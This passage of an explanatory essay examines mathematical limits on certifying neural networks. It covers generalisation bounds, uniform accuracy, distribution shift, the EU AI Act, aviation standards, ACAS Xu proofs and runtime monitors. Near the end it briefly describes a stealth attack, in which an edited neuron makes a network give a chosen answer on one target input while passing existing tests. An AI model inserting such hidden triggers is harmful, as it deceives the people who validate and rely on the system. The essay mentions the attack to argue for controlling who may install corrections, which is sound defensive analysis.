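The last row shows how weak a non-vacuous bound can be. GPT-2 Small's measured loss is equivalent to choosing at random among about 165 tokens, but the bound guarantees only that the loss is no worse than choosing at random among 29,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

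The bounds of Lotfi and Finzi cover only new next tokens after passages in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because many different tokens can follow the same passage. But a user's prompt is normally a new passage, which the bounds don't cover.

Bounds can be much tighter if only a small part of the model depends on the data in question. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers. They trained one copy in the usual way, then trained another to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. Only this small adjustment counts towards C. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy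 was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

The proof assumes that the original model doesn't depend on the training questions. Most of these questions came from public collections, so the model may have seen some of them. If it has, the guarantee does not strictly hold.

### Small error on average and small error everywhere

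All these bounds concern average error. A network with an error rate of 0.01% can still fail every time on some inputs. Uniform accuracy is much stricter, because it requires a small error on every input.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculated how many samples this takes. The target can be any function that a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of up to 3d neurons, and weights and biases no larger than c can compute. The learner knows this, may choose each sample point after seeing the earlier results, and receives the exact value of the function there. To guarantee an error of at most ε at every point of the unit cube, it needs at least

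(Ω / 32dε)ᵈ samples, where Ω = cᴸ(3d)ᴸ⁻¹ / 48.

With d = 15, L = 7, c = 2 and ε = 1/1024, this is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, although the target network has only about 11,000 weights and biases. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A small average squared error, by contrast, requires a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d.

Halving each side of a 15-dimensional cube gives 32,768 cells, so with fewer samples than that, at least one cell is empty. Cutting each side into ten gives 10¹⁵ cells. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike inside an empty cell. Its samples match those of a function that is zero everywhere, so the learner can't tell whether the spike exists. The spike hardly affects the average error because it takes up so little space.

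The bound depends heavily on how large the weights can be, because large weights allow tall, steep spikes. With c = 2, the functions can rise so steeply that keeping the error within 1/1024 everywhere is extremely demanding. If we reduce c to 0.1 in the same example, the bound falls to about 3 × 10²³ samples. At c = 0.05, it falls below one sample and sets no useful minimum.

The theorem also concerns the worst function in the class, and Berner and colleagues note that extra knowledge about the target function can remove the difficulty. In practice, they still saw gaps between average and worst-case error, though milder ones. A network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable had an average error of 0.0028 but a worst-case error of 0.19.

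Verification alone can't show that a network is accurate on inputs missing from the test data. A verifier has the trained network's weights, so it can search for small regions where the output changes sharply. But if the correct answer changes sharply, as when a rare combination of symptoms calls for a different diagnosis, the verifier has nothing to compare the network's output with.

### When future inputs come from somewhere else

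The sampling bounds also assume that future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a network misreads every snow-covered road sign and no others, and on average one test picture in 10,000 shows such a sign. A test set of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and the 3/N rule would then put the failure rate below 0.03%. If a tenth of the signs are covered in snow one winter, the failure rate rises to 10%, although the network hasn't changed.

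Test data can still bound the failure rate if we know how much the input distribution can change. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w, so the upper bound after N successful tests is 3w/N. In the snow example, w is 1,000 and the bound is 30%. However, engineers seldom know w, and w is infinite if completely new kinds of input can occur.

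Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail when the domain changes, unless labelled examples from the new domain are available. These examples are in effect a new test set, and the margin then depends only on how many there are, no longer on the size of the model's adjustment.

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) tried to assess generalisation without labels from the new conditions. They suggest that successful networks behave alike, while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. If so, networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right.

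One method trains several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the random choices made during training. For each pair of networks, a verifier finds the most their outputs differ on any input in a stated region. The method then repeatedly removes the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the others.

In one experiment, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They trained on a platform that ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and the verifier compared them on positions from −10 to 10. The method reduced 16 networks to three. When Amir and colleagues tested all 16 on a longer, shifted platform, only five did well, including the three the method had selected. Three networks chosen at random would all have been among those five less than 2% of the time. The method also picked out better networks in two other tasks, including controlling how fast a computer sends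 data over the internet.

The method compares networks on every input in the region, so the result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. However, someone has to describe the region in advance. That is easy for a cart whose state is four numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all photographs a car's camera might take. The method ranks networks but doesn't estimate how often the best one will fail.

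The larger difficulty is that agreement isn't evidence of correctness if the networks share a mistake. Networks trained on the same pictures may all have learned to recognise road signs by features that snow hides, and could then give the same wrong answer. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that separately written programs might fail together.

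## What do these limits mean for certifying AI in safety-critical use?

Whether these limits prevent certification depends on what the certifier requires. Nobody can prove that a large image classifier never fails, but a manufacturer can measure the classifier's error rate and can follow a documented process regardless of what the network computes. The European rules and the main technical standards mostly require measurements and documents.

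### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its detailed technical requirements to high-risk systems, such as safety components in medical devices or software used in hiring and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. They must also be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, and the article lists adversarial examples among the attacks to consider. The article doesn't set an error rate or a robustness radius, or require a proof.

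Published guidance on Article 15 focuses on measurement and documentation. Spain's AI regulator wants providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose, evaluate them statistically and record how they did so, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists evidence that includes documented error rates, robustness test reports and an alert for drops in performance.

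No theorem makes these demands impossible to meet. The sentence about attackers comes closest to being impossible, because "resilient" could mean that no attack ever succeeds, and nobody knows how to build a photograph classifier that withstands every attack. But the same paragraph requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", including ways to detect and respond to attacks. A provider can therefore comply even if adversarial perturbations can fool its network.

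Article 15 is also too vague to show whether a certified accuracy of, say, 66% at radius 2/255 would be appropriate, so a provider could choose a radius small enough to make almost any network look robust.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The stated reasons are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

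Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to many machines whose failure could kill people. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that for cars, civil aviation and railways, the Act relies on each sector's own laws to include requirements for AI. For aviation, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into the group covered by sector laws, while medical devices remain directly under the Act.

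Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing technical detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one such standard was available by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so a company that follows it still has to show separately that its system meets Article 15.

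The standards for Article 15 are further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on the part about accuracy. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, when national bodies comment on it, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

### Aviation rules and technical standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

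EASA had already set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Applicants have to define the operating domain, document their data and training, test the stability of the trained model and provide quantifiable bounds on its generalisation. These requirements combine documented process with measurement, but EASA has also studied formal proof as a source of evidence.

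EASA's request for generalisation bounds could conflict with the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues if the agency insisted on tight bounds from training data alone. A bound from an independent test set avoids this problem, but testing alone can't show that a system meets aviation's billion-hour target. So if a network's failure could cause a catastrophe, the aircraft needs something else to prevent it.

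The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable where people must be able to examine how the system reached its output. Applied literally, this would exclude most large networks, even those with excellent test results.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aerospace standards, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. For ordinary aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. Nobody can trace "recognise the runway" to particular weights in a network, so developers have to provide evidence about the data, the training and the finished model instead. The first version is limited to models that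 stop learning before they enter service. Companies can follow such a process despite the mathematical limits, but following it doesn't establish that the network is robust.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks comes closest to requiring proof. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to try to prove a property, such as the network giving the same answer throughout a region of inputs. The user chooses the property and the region, so the standard doesn't require any particular level of robustness. Because verification is NP-hard, some of these attempts will run out of time, but users can still follow the method.

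### Proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises the aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

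A network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and 13,305 weights and biases. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the network gives the advice with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), which also contains their NP-hardness proof. Their verifier extends the simplex method. It first treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, then repairs the neurons whose two values don't fit the ReLU function. It splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it many times, which let it avoid checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns.

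| Property, in simplified form | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
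| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Four other properties, one network each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The verifier proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and left five undecided. The settled cases took about ten days of computing. In later rounds of the verification competition, each ACAS Xu case had a time limit of less than two minutes, and the best verifiers settled them all. The property about strong turns, undecided in 2017, turned out to be false.

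These proofs are a success, since each one covers infinitely many situations. But none of the ten properties rules out a collision. Each concerns a single piece of advice, while whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of them, because every turn changes the next inputs. The verifier also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle have affected its results.

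Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the whole series of decisions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They simplified the system by rounding positions and speeds, then worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. Where they couldn't rule out a collision, they made the rounding finer, until they found cases in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide.

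The networks are unusually well suited to verification because they are small, their inputs have known physical ranges, and the original table gives the right advice. A camera-based system has none of these advantages; for example, no table lists the right answer for every photograph.

The table also allows a safer design. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed that the aircraft keep the parts of the table that cover situations where nobody has proved the network's advice acceptable. The network handles all other situations, which preserves most of the memory saving without requiring a proof for every input.

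### Making the task smaller

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about a whole network by restricting its operating domain, for example to motorways in daylight at no more than 80 kilometres per hour. The restriction makes the inputs in service more like the test inputs, so a measured error rate is more informative. If the domain is a set of numerical ranges, as for ACAS Xu, the verifier also has a smaller region to check, in which fewer neurons may switch between active and inactive.

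This assumes that the system can recognise when it has left the domain. A speed limit is easy to check, but daylight is harder, and no list of inequalities defines the set of pictures that a camera could take in daylight. For systems whose domain includes conditions like daylight, restricting the domain helps much more with the statistical limit than with the computation needed for verification. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who stays within the domain, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign at noon.

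A network can also abstain from answering if an input appears unlike its training data or its top scores are too close together. The designer then only has to ensure that the answers it gives are right. A network that always abstains never makes a mistake, so an error rate is meaningful only together with the share of inputs that the network answers. Abstaining must also be safe. A radiologist can review a difficult scan, but a pilot has little time to take control of an aircraft that is about to touch down.

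Florian Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that letting a system abstain doesn't avoid the limits on which robust classifiers can exist. Suppose a system answers every ordinary input correctly and, after any change of up to ε, either answers correctly or abstains. We can turn it into a classifier that always answers correctly after changes of up to ε/2. Given a changed input, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for any point on which the system doesn't abstain, and gives the system's answer for that point. Such a point always exists, because the original input lies within that distance and the system answers it correctly. Any point the classifier finds is within ε of the original input, so the answer is correct.

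The search could take far too long, so abstention may still make a robust system easier to compute. But if no robust classifier exists at radius ε/2, this kind of abstaining system can't exist at radius ε. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is difficult even when nobody is attacking the system. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in several general settings no algorithm can learn to recognise them reliably, because the training data don't show what those inputs will look like.

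### Letting something simpler take over

A monitor is a small program that watches the network and can switch control to a backup. Lui Sha and others developed this design for ordinary control software, and it often allows a proof that doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Suppose a network is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the network can accelerate it by at most 3, and the monitor checks the situation ten times a second. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The car then travels about 2 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs

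20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.2 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore lets the network drive only if the obstacle is more than about 43.2 metres away, and otherwise brakes. The car can't hit the obstacle, whatever the network does.

Using a monitor avoids having to check the network, which is NP-hard, or follow its decisions over an unlimited time, which is undecidable. The monitor is also small enough for engineers to verify as a program, including its rounding. The proof assumes that the brakes work as specified and that the measured distance is right. If the monitor relies on a second neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images, the proof also depends on that network. Monitors therefore work best when a simpler instrument, such as radar, can measure the danger.

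Redundancy is another option, and Article 15 mentions it explicitly. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01%. If they share a fifth of their errors, both are wrong on 0.2%, 20 times as many. Attacks make independence even less plausible. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin point out that a perturbation computed for one classifier often works on others, so an attacker may not need access to the network in use. A camera and a radar are likely to fail more independently than two networks that read the same picture. But Butler and Finelli warned that testers can't feasibly confirm that independence at very low failure rates.

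### Repairing and watching the system in service

After finding an error, engineers can add a corrector, an extra neuron that does not activate on earlier inputs but changes the network's answer on the one it got wrong. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces, which also helps attackers, makes such neurons easy to find. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin cite a calculation for 3 million random points in a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1. With a probability above 99%, each point has a plane that separates it from all the others, so one neuron can single out any of them.

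The earlier bound on random noise shows why. Suppose the error is at distance 0.9 from the centre, and the corrector responds to everything beyond a plane at distance 0.8. It then covers every input within 0.1 of the error. The chance that another random point lies beyond the plane is at most

½ (1 − 0.8²)²⁵,

or about 4 in 10¹². Even with 3 million earlier inputs, the corrector would almost certainly not affect any of them.

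A corrector avoids retraining and its computational limits, but someone must observe the error first. If there are very many weak points, as in the cube construction, engineers would need a corrector for nearly every one. Real images are also far from evenly spread, so a corrector can interfere with more inputs than this calculation suggests. Existing certificates remain valid only for regions where the new neuron is inactive.

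The same mathematics allows a stealth attack. Someone who can edit the network adds or alters a neuron so that the network gives a chosen answer on one target input, while its performance on a large validation set stays the same. Engineers therefore have to control who can install a correction, because a correction that passes the old tests may still be harmful.

Monitoring a system in service can detect failures that an out-of-date test set misses. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of failures rises from one to ten a day. The operator would notice quickly, but only if somebody finds out which decisions were wrong. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. NIST recommends continuous monitoring.

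Monitoring a system in use can't replace evidence gathered beforehand when a single failure can kill many people. Operators can count near misses, which are more common than accidents, but they have to assume that the two have similar causes. The fleet also has to be small or restricted enough at first that its failures are tolerable.

### Should the law specify numbers?

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin argue that anyone trying to impose "generically-worded, unquantified, regulations on AI reliability" must acknowledge the inevitability results. They concede that a gap remains between the theorems and practical computation. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić go further, writing that current AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors" because they lack robustness. They refer to a 2021 outline in which the Commission promised a "high level" of robustness. Article 15 requires an appropriate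 level, so their conclusion is hard to sustain under current law.

Defenders of the Act can reply that no single number would suit every product. A pixel radius that is sensible for a medical scan cannot be applied to software that ranks job applicants. The article therefore leaves the details to standards and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Flexible wording also lets the requirements become stricter as the technology improves.

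The mathematicians' best answer is that flexibly worded requirements still need numbers. Whoever decides whether a system passes has to choose a distance measure, a radius, an operating domain and an acceptable share of failures. Until the standards exist, providers make these choices themselves. The theorems can help to avoid absurd choices, such as a robustness target that only a classifier with an error rate too low to measure could meet.

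It is therefore reasonable to keep numbers out of the Act but not out of the standards. A standard for one type of scanner could require, for example, 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 on a new test set. A company could meet or fail that requirement, and doctors could argue about whether 60% is enough.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious kind of certification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

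The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on acceleration and braking, its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and its proof is a few lines of arithmetic. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this approach to far more capable AI. NP-hardness doesn't rule this out, because they can choose systems that are easy to verify, or have an AI system supply a proof with each plan it suggests. Checking a proof is normally much easier than finding one, but this only helps if a short proof exists.

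Andrew Dickson doubts that this can work for the most serious dangers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that a proof applies to a mathematical model and gives no strong guarantee about the world. The braking proof does not apply on ice if the model assumes dry asphalt. He adds that many of the threats people worry about most are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, we would need a model of the human body and detailed measurements of the people exposed to it.

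Supporters of guaranteed safety can reasonably reply that a model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow for every braking force from icy to dry conditions, and the proof then covers them all, but with a longer stopping distance. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using imperfect models with safety margins. An explicit model also lets people criticise its assumptions and lets a monitor check them in service, which is impossible if they are hidden in a network's weights.

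Dickson's argument is stronger for the molecule. A model that allowed for everything we don't know about the body could give a guarantee only by classifying almost every new drug as possibly lethal. Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with such models in time. That doubt looks weaker for finding proofs, now that OpenAI's AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof and Claude Code has helped to build a verifier that nearly won the competition. But finding proofs faster doesn't provide the missing measurements of the body.

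Both sides can cite ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran found the collisions because they explicitly modelled how the aircraft move, which the proofs about single pieces of advice didn't do. But a proof of safety in that model would have assumed perfect sensors and an intruding aircraft that never turns.
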